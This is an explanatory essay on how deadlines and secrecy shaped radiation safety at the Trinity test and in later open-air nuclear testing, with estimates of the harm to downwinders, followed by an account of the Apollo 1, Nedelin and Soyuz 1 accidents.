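On 10 July, six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved a rule for evacuation. The Army would move people if their total dose was likely to reach 60 to 100 R. The daily limit for workers was 0.1 R, so the rule allowed 600 to 1,000 times as much:

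60 ÷ 0.1 = 600 and 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000

The National Security Archive gives the ratio as 50, which is wrong for this rule but correct for the 5 R that the safety plan allowed test staff in a single exposure. The doctors were thinking of a dose spread over about two weeks, so it is fairer to compare it with the 1.4 R a worker could receive in that time. Neighbours could receive 43 to 71 times as much before anyone moved them. On 14 July the doctors set the limit at 75 R over two weeks, with a peak of 15 R an hour.

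Nolan and Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, had advised that 68 R over two weeks would cause no permanent injury and probably not even radiation sickness. They were considering illness within days or weeks, not the later cancers that doctors already knew X-rays and radium could cause. By the modern estimate given earlier, a dose of 60 to 100 R would cause roughly six to ten cancers per 100 people.

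The rule also counted only radiation from outside the body, not from dust that people inhaled or swallowed. Hempelmann had calculated, though, that in a bad case people 30 miles away might exceed the plutonium limit within 22 hours. Local ranchers drank rainwater from their roofs and milk from their own cows. About 4.8 of the bomb's 6 kilograms of plutonium would scatter without splitting, and the monitors' instruments could not measure it well.

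The Army did prepare to move people. It stationed about 140 soldiers nearby with vehicles, tents and enough supplies for 450 people for two days. Groves's staff also prepared a cover story that an ammunition dump containing gas shells had blown up and people had to leave for 24 hours to escape the gas. The Army could have used this story to evacuate people after the explosion without revealing the bomb. Moving the nearest families the night before would have required a different story and made the secret harder to keep, but it would not necessarily have delayed the test.

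### The date and the weather

President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam on 17 July, and Groves wanted him to know by then whether the bomb worked. Groves asked for a test on 14 July, but the test team wanted the 17th, and Oppenheimer told Groves the parts would not be ready before the 16th.

Jack Hubbard, the test's meteorologist, had recommended 18 to 21 July, and 12 to 14 July as the second-best dates. 16 July fell between these periods, and the forecast was for thunderstorms. Hubbard agreed that the test could go ahead, though not in the best conditions for every experiment.

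The test was due at 4 a.m. on 16 July, but it was raining, and rain could have washed radioactive dust out of the cloud and concentrated it on a small area. Groves and Oppenheimer waited an hour and a half, although more people would then be awake to see the flash. At about 4.45 Hubbard forecast that conditions at 5.30 would be "possible but not ideal", and they went ahead. The delay was a concession to safety, but the date limited how long they were willing to wait. In 1970 Groves still complained that Hubbard had not made a sound prediction, which seems unfair because Hubbard had recommended other days.

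Waiting for Hubbard's preferred weather would have delayed the test by two to five days. Truman did not mention the weapon to Stalin until a week into the conference, so he would still have had the result in time for that conversation. Groves could not have known this, and with the delay Truman would have begun the talks without knowing whether he had a bomb. But Groves had refused to warn the neighbours because he assumed the weather would be good, and nobody warned them when it turned out poor.

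### The day of the test

The bomb exploded at 5.29 a.m. on top of a 100-foot tower. Its force was equal to about 21,000 tons of TNT, at least twice what the laboratory's theorists had predicted. Because the fireball touched the ground, it sucked up hundreds of tons of soil. The monitors first expected the cloud to go north-west, but most of the fallout came down to the north-east.

At 8.30 Magee measured about 20 R an hour in what the scientists later named Hot Canyon, some 20 miles from the tower. Nineteen minutes later, two monitors on the highway east of the village of Bingham recorded 6.5 R an hour, which one of them called "dangerously close to the evacuation limit". Radios were failing, so they drove to tell their chief, Joseph Hoffman. Another monitor, Arthur Breslow, had forgotten his respirator and breathed through a slice of bread as he drove through the dust to find a working radio.

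Hoffman sent word that doses in the area might reach 90% of the limit. The reading in Hot Canyon was above the peak limit of 15 R an hour, but he believed nobody lived there. Readings then fell, and at about 1 p.m. he sent the evacuation troops away. That afternoon a meter in the town of Carrizozo went off its scale. The radiation there turned out to be weak, but the troops would already have been gone if it had been dangerous.

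The Los Alamos scientists later estimated the gamma dose in several places over the first two weeks:

| | Dose over two weeks | Compared with the workers' limit |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' limit | 1.4 R | – |
| Bingham, outdoors | 15 R | 11 times |
| White Store, a nearby settlement, outdoors | 19 R | 14 times |
| Ratliff family's house | 47 R | 34 times |
| Evacuation rule of 10 July | 60–100 R | 43–71 times |
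| Hot Canyon, outdoors | 100 R | 71 times |

Anyone outdoors in Bingham received about 3 R from the morning's peak alone. The whole village would probably have met today's threshold for evacuation or shelter, which is 1 to 5 R over four days.

### The Ratliffs and the cattle

Army agents had tried to map everyone living within 40 miles. The day after the test, Hempelmann and another doctor, Hymer Friedell, investigated Hot Canyon and found a house missing from the map, out of sight of the road and about a mile from the highest readings. An elderly couple named Ratliff lived there with their young grandson. Mr Ratliff later said the ground and fence posts had looked "frosted" for several days. Rain on the night after the test had probably washed fallout from the roof into the family's drinking water.

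The doctors decided against evacuation because the radiation had already fallen. The estimated dose of 47 R was below the limit of 75 R, but it did not include any fallout the family had breathed, eaten or drunk. Over the next two years, doctors and Army agents visited at least seven times under pretexts to check on the family's health, and they never gave the real reason, even after Hiroshima had ended the need to hide the bomb. CDC found no sign that anyone tried to reduce the ranchers' exposure. Hempelmann said decades later that a few people had probably received too much radiation, but "they couldn't prove it and we couldn't prove it".

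A girls' camp near Ruidoso also received significant fallout, but no monitors went there. Barbara Kent was at the camp that summer, learning tap and ballet with nine other girls, according to Blume's *U.S. lawmakers move urgently to recognize survivors* (2021).

Up to 600 cattle showed signs of burns from dust that had settled on their backs. Some lost hair, which grew back discoloured. Their skin probably received a dose of around 20,000 R, far higher than any person received, because cattle stay outdoors, while people wash and change clothes. The Army bought 75 of the animals and studied them at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

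On 21 July Warren reported to Groves that no house his staff had investigated had received a dangerous amount of radiation, according to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history. But he called the dust a potentially very serious hazard over an area about 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, and advised holding any similar test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. The next day he was much blunter with Nolan, calling the test "a narrow escape". He wrote that monitors had found 30 to 40 R "near a lot of houses", and that the steady wind originally planned for would have caused many deaths.

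### How many people did the fallout harm?

Nobody followed the health of the people downwind, and New Mexico had no cancer registry for about 30 years after the test. In *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico* (2020), Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute therefore had to estimate the harm from radiation doses instead of counting cases. They estimated doses for the 581,489 people living in the state in 1945 from measurements made within three weeks of the test. They included contaminated food, water and air, using interviews with elderly residents about what people ate in the 1940s. To convert doses into cancers, they used risks derived mainly from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

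The table shows the study's estimates for 1945 to 2034. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true number if the study's assumptions are right. The solid cancers exclude thyroid cancer and most skin cancers.

| | Expected without the test | Excess cancers | Share due to fallout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid cancers | 183,000 | 210–460 | 0.12–0.25% |
| Thyroid cancer | 2,170 | 80–530 | 3.6–20% |
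| Leukaemia (most types) | 2,900 | up to 10 | 0.02–0.31% |

The average estimates are about 320 solid cancers and 240 thyroid cancers, or 560 in all. The average share of thyroid cancers due to fallout is 9.7%, and in the five worst-hit counties the range is 17 to 58%. The share is much higher for thyroid cancers than for other cancers because the fallout, like Hanford's releases, contained radioactive iodine.

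The number of solid cancers varies by chance by about 430 cases either way, which would have hidden the extra cases even in a perfect registry. Thyroid cancers vary by only about 47, so a registry begun in 1945 might well have shown an excess of 240.

The US Centers for Disease Control reported in 2010 that radiation levels in public areas had reached 10,000 times what is allowed today. That figure compares hourly rates, not total doses, and the rates fell quickly. In Hot Canyon, the rate dropped from about 20 roentgens an hour to 0.5 by the following evening. The agency concluded that it knew too little about what people had inhaled and swallowed to say how much the test had harmed them.

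**Infant deaths.** In 1947 Kathryn Behnke, a chiropractor in Roswell, wrote to Warren that about 35 infants had died there in August 1945. Warren's assistant replied that he could find no relevant data and that the public was in no danger. State records reached him soon afterwards. Tucker and Alvarez later found that infant mortality in New Mexico was 89.1 per 1,000 births in 1944, 100.8 in 1945 and 78.2 in 1946. In September 1945 it reached 187.8. They calculate that infants' risk of dying was 56% higher than usual from August to October, and that the rise was almost certainly not due to chance.

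The rise in infant mortality needs an explanation, but radiation is a doubtful one. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that infants in the five worst-hit counties received an average of about 0.005 gray to the bone marrow, roughly a hundredth of the Ratliffs' estimated dose and far below the levels that kill within weeks. Roswell, where infant mortality rose by 52% in 1945, is also well south of the main fallout. Tucker and Alvarez ruled out unusual heat and floods, but other causes, such as an epidemic, remain possible. But the argument against radiation depends on dose estimates that could be badly wrong for families who drank contaminated water.

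**The downwinders' objections.** Tina Cordova, a campaigner for people who lived under the fallout, called the institute's risk figures "guesstimates", according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2020). She objected that the researchers had taken no new soil or water samples, had relied on an old fallout map and had not dealt with the infant deaths. New samples could improve the map, but they would not contain the iodine that caused most of the thyroid dose, because it decayed within months. Fallout from later tests in Nevada would also complicate the results.

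Cordova had asked for modern weather modelling of the fallout. Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026) have since done this in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, combining historical weather data with a model of how particles travel. Their results are consistent with a 1987 government analysis of the first 24 hours, and they estimate that some fallout reached 46 states within ten days. But their map divides the country into squares about 10 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to show what fell on a single ranch.

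## How did Cold War rivalry shape open-air nuclear testing, and whom did the fallout harm?

For five years after Trinity, the United States tested nuclear weapons only on Pacific atolls. In January 1951, it began dropping atomic bombs on a desert valley 65 miles from Las Vegas, despite Stafford Warren's advice to test at least 150 miles from any home. By the end of 1962, it had exploded nearly 100 nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada.

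### The Nevada site

Testing in the Pacific was slow and expensive, so in 1948 military officials asked about a site at home. *Origins of the Nevada Test Site* (Fehner and Gosling, 2000), an official history, describes the secret study that followed. In it, the Navy meteorologist Howard Hutchinson thought tests in the dry south-west would do no harm, although the wind would carry some fallout over inhabited land to the east. If that was unacceptable, he suggested the coast of North Carolina, where the fallout would blow out to sea. But people lived on almost all the suitable land there. In March 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that a site in the continental United States was "not desirable" except in a national emergency.

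The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, and North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The war needed ships and aircraft, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered postponing the next Pacific tests. Within three weeks of the invasion, the Commission asked for a new search.

Planners compared three military ranges by the number of people living downwind within 125 miles. They counted over 350,000 for Dugway in Utah, over 15,000 for the New Mexico range used for the Trinity test, and 4,100 for the north-western part of a gunnery range in Nevada. They then chose the southern part of the Nevada range, which was closer to an airfield and supplies and harder to see from public roads. Las Vegas was well within 125 miles of this site, so the figure of 4,100 no longer applied. IEER's *Excerpts from documents and books*, a collection of official papers with commentary, concludes that convenience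 weighed heavily in the choice.

A panel that included Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller advised that detonating a 25-kiloton bomb on a tower would be acceptable in the right weather. The panel expected some fallout outside the site even on the best days. It described the risk as "the probability that people will receive perhaps a little more radiation" than doctors considered absolutely safe.

The emergency that had restarted the search for a test site ended in September 1950, when the Joint Chiefs found that they could spare the ships after all. The Commission still wanted the Nevada site because it expected to test often and did not want to depend on one distant atoll. President Truman approved the site on 18 December, after China had entered the war, and the first bomb fell 40 days later. Los Alamos needed this series, which one official called the "Hurry-Up Operation", to check for design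 flaws before the Pacific tests that spring, so the Nevada site did save time.

The draft announcement included a page on radiation safety. The Joint Chiefs wanted to remove every mention of radioactive danger, and the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, agreed to drop the page because he feared there would otherwise be no announcement. Officials planning the publicity had already agreed that the most important thing was "making the public feel at home with neutrons trotting around".

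### Shot Harry

At 5.05 am on 19 May 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded Harry, a 32-kiloton bomb, on a 300-foot tower. Its advisers had waited three days for a wind that would carry the fallout over nearly empty country. The cloud went further south than they had forecast and passed over St George, Utah, a town of about 4,500 people.

Gordon Dunning, an adviser to the Commission, presents the response as a success in *Protective and Remedial Measures Taken Following Three Incidents of Fallout* (1968). In his account, monitors near St George saw radiation rising at 8.45. By 9.10 an instrument contaminated by fallout read 0.32 R an hour, and a cleaner one read 0.22. At 9.25 the test site told Frank Butrico, who led the monitoring team, to get people indoors. The sheriff arranged a radio announcement, and most of the town was under cover from 9.40 to 11.30.

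Butrico remembered it differently when he testified in a 1982 trial. According to *Dirty Harry put radiation needle off the dial*, a newspaper article, he said his instrument went off its scale between 9.15 and 9.30. He telephoned the test site and was told to "wait". When he called again at 9.45, the safety official there had no concrete plan beyond washing cars and trying to get people indoors. Rice (2023), in *Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature*, also discusses allegations that the Commission falsified its report on the timing.

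In both versions the warning came after the fallout had begun to arrive. The Commission sometimes paid families living close to the site to leave the day before a test. It could also have asked the people of St George to stay indoors that morning until the cloud had passed, which would not have delayed the test.

Dunning puts the lifetime dose in St George from the Harry test at about 2.5 rads, half the current annual limit for a radiation worker. He concedes that staying indoors for two hours prevented only a small part of that dose. His figure excludes the dose from radioactive material that people swallowed or inhaled.

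The Commission announced that none of the fallout levels were hazardous. *Atomic Fall Out* (1953), a comment in a local newspaper two days after the test, pointed out that the Commission had nevertheless asked families to stay indoors. The newspaper also asked whether radiation might "accumulate within our bodies", as radioactive iodine does.

### Dead sheep and court cases

About 4,400 of the 11,700 sheep that had grazed near the test site died that spring and summer, most of them newborn lambs. Utah History to Go's *Nuclear Testing and the Downwinders* recounts that the Commission blamed malnutrition. The ranchers sued the government and lost in 1956. In 1982 the same judge ruled that government officials had deceived his court by withholding evidence and ordered a new trial, but an appeals court overturned that decision.

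Nearly 1,000 people brought a separate lawsuit over cancers and other illnesses. In 1984, Judge Bruce Jenkins held the government liable in a 215-page ruling described in *Allen v. United States* (Monson, 1985). He found for the plaintiffs in about ten of 24 test cases. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because American law protects the government from lawsuits over policy decisions, even careless ones. The court did not decide whether fallout had caused the cancers.

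### Castle Bravo

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion. The United States had exploded a much more powerful one the year before, but it was the size of a building, and the military wanted hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a bomb of this kind in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They expected about 5 or 6 megatons, but the explosion released 15, roughly a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

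The error came from the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). When neutrons hit lithium, they can produce tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. Natural lithium has two forms, which react differently:

lithium-6 + neutron → tritium + helium

lithium-7 + fast neutron → tritium + helium + neutron

About 40% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6, and the designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But fusion produces neutrons fast enough to split lithium-7 too, which made much more tritium and therefore more fusion. The extra neutrons also split more of the uranium around the fuel, and this fission produced most of the fallout.

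The physicists had overlooked the reaction, which laboratory measurements could have revealed, but they did not knowingly skip a check. The decision to fire despite the wind is harder to excuse. The first forecasts predicted that the fallout would miss the inhabited islands. By the midnight briefing the winds had become less favourable, and some were blowing towards Rongelap, an atoll about 115 miles to the east. The commanders went ahead without moving the islanders, although the Navy had moved them before much smaller tests in 1946. Waiting for a better wind might have taken days, and evacuating 64 people from Rongelap would have been a small job for a fleet that size.

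Before the Bravo test, some experts believed that a very large explosion on the ground would drop intense fallout only nearby and carry the rest into the upper atmosphere. Bravo proved them wrong. The explosion was larger than predicted, which made the fallout much worse, but a bomb of the predicted size would also have contaminated Rongelap in that wind.

White ash began falling on Rongelap about five hours after the explosion. Nobody had told the islanders what it was, and children played in it. The task force evacuated 28 American servicemen from a neighbouring atoll 28 to 34 hours after the test, but evacuated Rongelap only after about 51 hours. By then the islanders had received about 175 rads (1.75 Sv). Many vomited, lost hair or developed burns.

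Dunning used a standard rule that radiation from fallout falls in proportion to *t*^−1.2, where *t* is the time since the explosion. The dose that someone receives between times *t*₁ and *t*₂ is then proportional to

*t*₁^−0.2 − *t*₂^−0.2

Assuming all the ash arrived at five hours, the islanders' dose would have been about a fifth lower, at 140 rads, if they had left at 28.5 hours, when the first Americans did. If they had left at 12 hours, it would have been about 75 rads. Most of the benefit of evacuating them depended on doing it on the first day.

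The task force also evacuated 154 people from Utirik, further east, by the end of the fourth day. One argument against evacuating them was that it would attract attention in the worldwide debate over testing. Dunning praises the safety plans and notes that nobody was hurt in the evacuations, but the task force used these plans only after the islanders had been exposed.

The people of Rongelap returned in 1957. Most of those who had been young children during the test later developed thyroid nodules, and a boy who had been one year old died of leukaemia at 19. In 1985 the islanders left again because they did not trust assurances that the atoll was safe.

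The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. All 23 men on board developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, wrongly said the boat must have been well inside the danger zone. Dunning mentions the fishermen only in a footnote.

### Soviet, British and French tests

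Between 1949 and 1989, the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, on the steppe of Kazakhstan, over 100 of them in the open air. It did not warn or evacuate the villagers downwind of the first test, in August 1949. Fallout from a 1956 test put more than 600 people from the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk in hospital with radiation sickness. From 1957, doctors at a clinic monitored the local population under the pretence of treating brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock. American officials had also used false pretexts after Trinity.

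The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that shortly before the first Soviet fusion test, in 1953, his team realised nobody had planned for fallout. The bomb was due to explode on a tower. Dropping it from an aircraft would have reduced the fallout but delayed the test by months. Officials chose instead to evacuate villagers by truck, and some could not go home until the following spring. The decision was hurried, but it put the villagers' safety ahead of secrecy and convenience.

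Britain tested its first bombs in Australia. In October 1953 it fired one at Emu Field in winds that its own scientists had predicted would cause unacceptable fallout, according to a 1985 Australian Royal Commission. The planners also failed to consider the Aboriginal people living at Wallatinna, who described a black mist passing over them and making them ill.

France began testing in the Algerian desert in 1960 and later moved to French Polynesia. In July 1974, a cloud from one of its last open-air tests drifted to Tahiti. The authorities knew it was coming but gave no warning. About 110,000 people may have received more than 0.001 Sv, a small dose for each person. France had little basis for claiming ignorance or a wartime emergency, since it had been testing in the open air for 14 years and Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped doing so in 1963.

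### How iodine reaches a child's thyroid

Iodine-131 settles on pasture with the rest of the fallout. A cow grazes a wide area of contaminated grass and passes some of the iodine into its milk within a day or so. The thyroid gland collects iodine to make hormones, and it takes up the radioactive kind in the same way as ordinary iodine. A one-year-old's thyroid weighs about a tenth as much as an adult's, so the same amount of radioactive iodine gives it roughly ten times the dose. Young children also tend to drink more milk than adults, and goat's milk contains more of the iodine than cow's milk.

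Nobody measured iodine-131 in Utah's milk in 1953, so doses had to be reconstructed later. Harold Knapp of the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the Harry test gave infants in St George thyroid doses of 120 to 440 rads. Dunning dismissed such reconstructions. He complained that one relied on readings taken outside a bar, miles from the pasture, and noted that iodine levels on two parts of one farm had differed by a factor of seven. His objections show how uncertain Knapp's estimate was, but not that it was too high.

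The Commission could easily have checked milk for iodine in 1953 and reduced people's exposure without delaying a test. A Hanford biologist had secretly measured iodine in farm animals in 1946. Iodine-131 decays so quickly that storing milk as powder or cheese for eight weeks removes more than 99% of it. After tests in July 1962, Utah officials measured the iodine in milk and persuaded about two thirds of the producers around Salt Lake City to feed their cows stored hay or turn the milk into other products. A federal council then criticised the officials for acting too soon.

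Doctors later examined children in St George and in Safford, an Arizona town with little fallout. Time's *Radiation Fallout in Utah* reports thyroid nodules in 70 of 2,000 children in St George and 25 of 1,400 in Safford. A difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. But most nodules are harmless, and the two towns may have differed in other ways.

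In 1997, the National Cancer Institute published nationwide estimates of the iodine-131 doses from the Nevada tests, about six years after finishing most of the work. The official review, *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 1999), found the methods generally reasonable. The average thyroid dose was about 2 rads for the population of 160 million, and about 10 rads for many of those under 20.

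The cancer institute separately estimated that these doses would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer over people's lifetimes, with a central estimate of 49,000, or about one case for every 3,300 people. The reviewers thought the true number was probably in the lower part of the range, because cancer registries showed little sign of a widespread increase. They also questioned the assumption that even the smallest dose adds some risk.

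Children who drank milk from a family cow or goat faced a much higher risk than the national average. The researchers had fallout measurements from fewer than 100 places, too few to estimate individual doses reliably. The reviewers advised against screening the public, because it could lead to unnecessary operations and they had no evidence that it would save lives. About 90% of people with the usual type of radiation-related thyroid cancer are alive 30 years after diagnosis.

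### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Bravo turned fallout into a worldwide political issue. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers collected about 300,000 baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a long-lived product of nuclear explosions that builds up in bones and teeth.

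Defenders of testing replied that fallout added little to natural radiation. They were right about the average person. In 1963, the peak year, fallout added about 0.0001 Sv, compared with roughly 0.0024 Sv a year from natural sources. Their critics multiplied that small dose by the population of the world. With 3.2 billion people and the risk estimate given earlier, that single year's dose would cause about 32,000 cancers:

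3,200,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 32,000

The answer assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses. Sakharov made a similar argument while working in the Soviet weapons programme, and estimated that every megaton exploded in the air would eventually claim about 10,000 victims.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments wanted an agreement. They could not agree on inspections to detect underground tests, so the treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests only in the air, in space and under water. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council call the treaty "one reflection of public concern". Scientists and campaigners had built political pressure against open-air testing,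 but the crisis and the option of testing underground also made it easier for governments to stop.

The treaty reduced fallout without ending the arms race. More than 800 of the 928 tests in Nevada took place underground. The first contained underground explosion there took place in 1957, so a safer method was available, at least for smaller bombs, for several years before the treaty.

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, carries out nuclear tests, and that later statements left unclear whether Trump meant explosions. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) quotes specialists who warned that full tests would lead other countries to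 test too and help them catch up.

So far the government has relied on other methods. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China is testing in secret. A fusion plant under construction in New Mexico would expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast without exploding a bomb, according to nuclear-news (2026). The United States and China are also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

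### Compensation

After the downwinders lost in court, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. It pays people who lived in certain areas during the tests and later developed a listed disease, without requiring them to prove that fallout caused it. Many recipients would have become ill anyway, but almost no individual could prove the cause, so requiring proof would have excluded nearly everyone the fallout did harm.

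The original Act covered parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona but not the people living downwind of the Trinity test in New Mexico. It expired in 2024. Congress renewed it in July 2025 and extended it to New Mexico, 80 years after the test. By November 2026 people had filed over 67,000 claims under the renewed law, and the government had approved over 14,000 and awarded more than $1 billion, according to the Justice Department (2026). Payments range from $25,000 to $100,000.

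The law still leaves out many people. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) describes a bill introduced in August 2026 that would add Guam, Colorado, Montana and the rest of Nevada and Arizona, cover veterans who cleaned up radioactive debris at Enewetak, and raise the payment to $150,000. The Marshall Islanders have a separate settlement from 1986. A tribunal set up under it awarded more than $2 billion in damages, but its fund ran out after paying a small fraction of that.

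## How did the race to the Moon contribute to the Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 deaths?

The United States and the Soviet Union also competed in space. In 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President Kennedy set the goal of landing Americans on the Moon before 1970. By 1967 each country had a new spacecraft almost ready to carry people, and the first crew assigned to each died that year. The three Apollo 1 astronauts died in a fire on 27 January while rehearsing for a planned launch on 21 February. In April the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes on Soyuz 1 failed.

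### The fire in Apollo 1

Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were lying in their capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket in Florida, practising a countdown. Technicians had sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), slightly above the 14.7 psi of the air outside. In space the cabin would have held oxygen at only 5 psi. Since ordinary air is about 21% oxygen, the crew had more than five times the normal amount around them:

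16.7 ÷ (14.7 × 0.21) ≈ 5.4

Many materials that burn slowly in air burn fiercely in that much oxygen. The cabin contained plenty of them, including Velcro strips and nylon nets for catching dropped objects. Its wiring had Teflon insulation, which resists fire but wears through easily. NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, the official investigation, found many examples of badly installed wiring and a wrench socket left in the spacecraft. The board never identified the exact source of the fire but thought an electric arc near the floor was most likely.

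| Time after the crew first reported fire | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds before | Brief loss of power, probably when the fire started |
| 7 seconds | Fire becomes intense |
| 15 seconds | Cabin bursts |
| 25 seconds | Cabin atmosphere is lethal |
| 5 minutes | Rescuers have all three hatches open |
| 9 minutes | First firefighters arrive |
| 12 minutes | First doctors arrive |

The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure in the cabin held it shut. Even before the fire, the extra 2 psi in the cabin pushed on each square foot of the hatch with a force of 288 pounds, which rose to about 2,000 pounds by the time the cabin burst. Even without that pressure, getting out would have taken at least 90 seconds, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but feared that it might open by accident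 in space. This deliberate trade-off relied on NASA's belief that it had removed everything that could start a fire.

NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, a label it routinely used for tests with fuelled rockets, explosives or altitude chambers. This test involved none of these. The astronauts had asked to practise an emergency exit at the end of it, because the next rehearsal would use a fuelled rocket. The safety office at the launch site considered the misclassification the key finding, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. But firefighters standing by could hardly have saved the crew, who had 25 seconds to get through a hatch that took 90 to open. Classing the test as hazardous would have helped mainly if someone had then questioned the use of oxygen in the cabin.

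### Warnings before the fire

NASA had used pure oxygen throughout its earlier crewed programmes, Mercury and Gemini. The Apollo 1 capsule had already spent more than six hours filled with oxygen above normal air pressure, about two and a half times as long as on the day of the fire. In testimony published by NASA, Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, cited over 3,000 hours of testing experience. Even if none of those hours had involved a fire, they would not have shown that the risk was negligible, because with an average of one fire per 1,000 hours, there is a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 hours without one. The Senate committee blamed the long run of successes for NASA's complacency. Complacency also played a part in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

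*Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, describes several warnings before the Apollo 1 fire. In March 1965 Joseph Shea, the Apollo spacecraft programme manager, and his colleagues compared pure oxygen with a mixture of gases for the cabin. They chose oxygen as safer, simpler and lighter, but most of the studies they used dealt with fires in space. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Shea about fires on the ground. Three weeks before the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's medical director complained that hazardous materials were harder to eliminate from Apollo than from earlier spacecraft.

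Thomas Baron, an inspector for the capsule's manufacturer, North American Aviation, had collected complaints about poor workmanship and broken safety rules. The company dismissed him on 5 January 1967 after he leaked them to reporters. Some company officials later told Congress that about half of his charges were well founded, although he relied heavily on gossip and could not support his claim that a colleague knew what had caused the fire.

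NASA's own managers also criticized the company. In late 1965 George Mueller, the head of crewed spaceflight, asked General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, to find out why North American was late and over budget. The *Phillips Report* (1965) describes poor workmanship, defects that the company's inspectors missed, and hardware that left the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do. It contains no warning about fire or cabin oxygen. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says the report had little direct bearing on the disaster, which is fair as far as the oxygen is concerned. But the Apollo 1 capsule was on the production line when Phillips's team inspected the company, and it later reached Florida with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished. Congress learned of the review only after the fire, and NASA officials at first told senators they knew of no such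 report.

The best evidence that the deadline contributed comes from James Webb, the head of NASA. In November 1967 he told the Senate committee that the redesign used some knowledge that was available before the fire but that "we could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of flammable material as an example, though he may have meant that some of the knowledge behind that change came only after the fire.

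Many experts thought the test was safe, and schedule pressure does not explain why. Borman said he would have entered the capsule that day without fear. Within days of the Apollo fire, two airmen died in an oxygen fire in an Air Force test chamber in Texas, so the misjudgment was not unique to the Moon programme. North American and NASA had tested materials mainly one at a time, without fully understanding how they would burn together in a cabin. The review board closely reproduced the accident by setting fire to a full-scale mock-up. It published its report less than ten weeks after the fire, so there would have been time to run such a test while the capsule was still in the factory.

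Poor design and a failure to recognise the danger explain most of the Apollo 1 fire, while the deadline made known improvements harder to adopt. Grissom had said a few weeks earlier that conquering space was "worth the risk of life". He had accepted the dangers of spaceflight, but he could not give informed consent to a danger during a ground test, one his managers had not recognised.

### The Nedelin explosion

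The Soviet Union had already suffered a much deadlier accident in 1960, as engineers prepared for the first launch of the R-16, a long-range missile. The deadline was clearly to blame. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* reports that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin brought the launch forward from July 1961 to before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

Electrical faults appeared once the rocket was full of fuel. Workers suggested draining it before repairs, but Nedelin refused, according to NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age*. Draining it would have delayed the launch by at least several hours, according to Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster*. The anniversary was still two weeks away, so there was time to do it. On 24 October, while people were still working around the rocket, the second-stage engine ignited and burned into the fuel tank below. The Space Review puts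 the death toll at between 60 and 150, including Nedelin. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the official Soviet press did not report the truth until 1989, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*.

### Soyuz 1

By early 1967 the Soviet Union had not launched a cosmonaut for almost two years, while the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular flight around May Day, in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. The plan was to launch Komarov in Soyuz 1 and three more cosmonauts in Soyuz 2 the next day. The two craft would dock, and two of the Soyuz 2 crew would cross to Komarov's ship in spacesuits.

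Three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had failed, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, a history based on mission recordings, diaries and memoirs. The first craft could not point itself correctly for its return and was destroyed. The second craft's rocket exploded on the launch pad. The third came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

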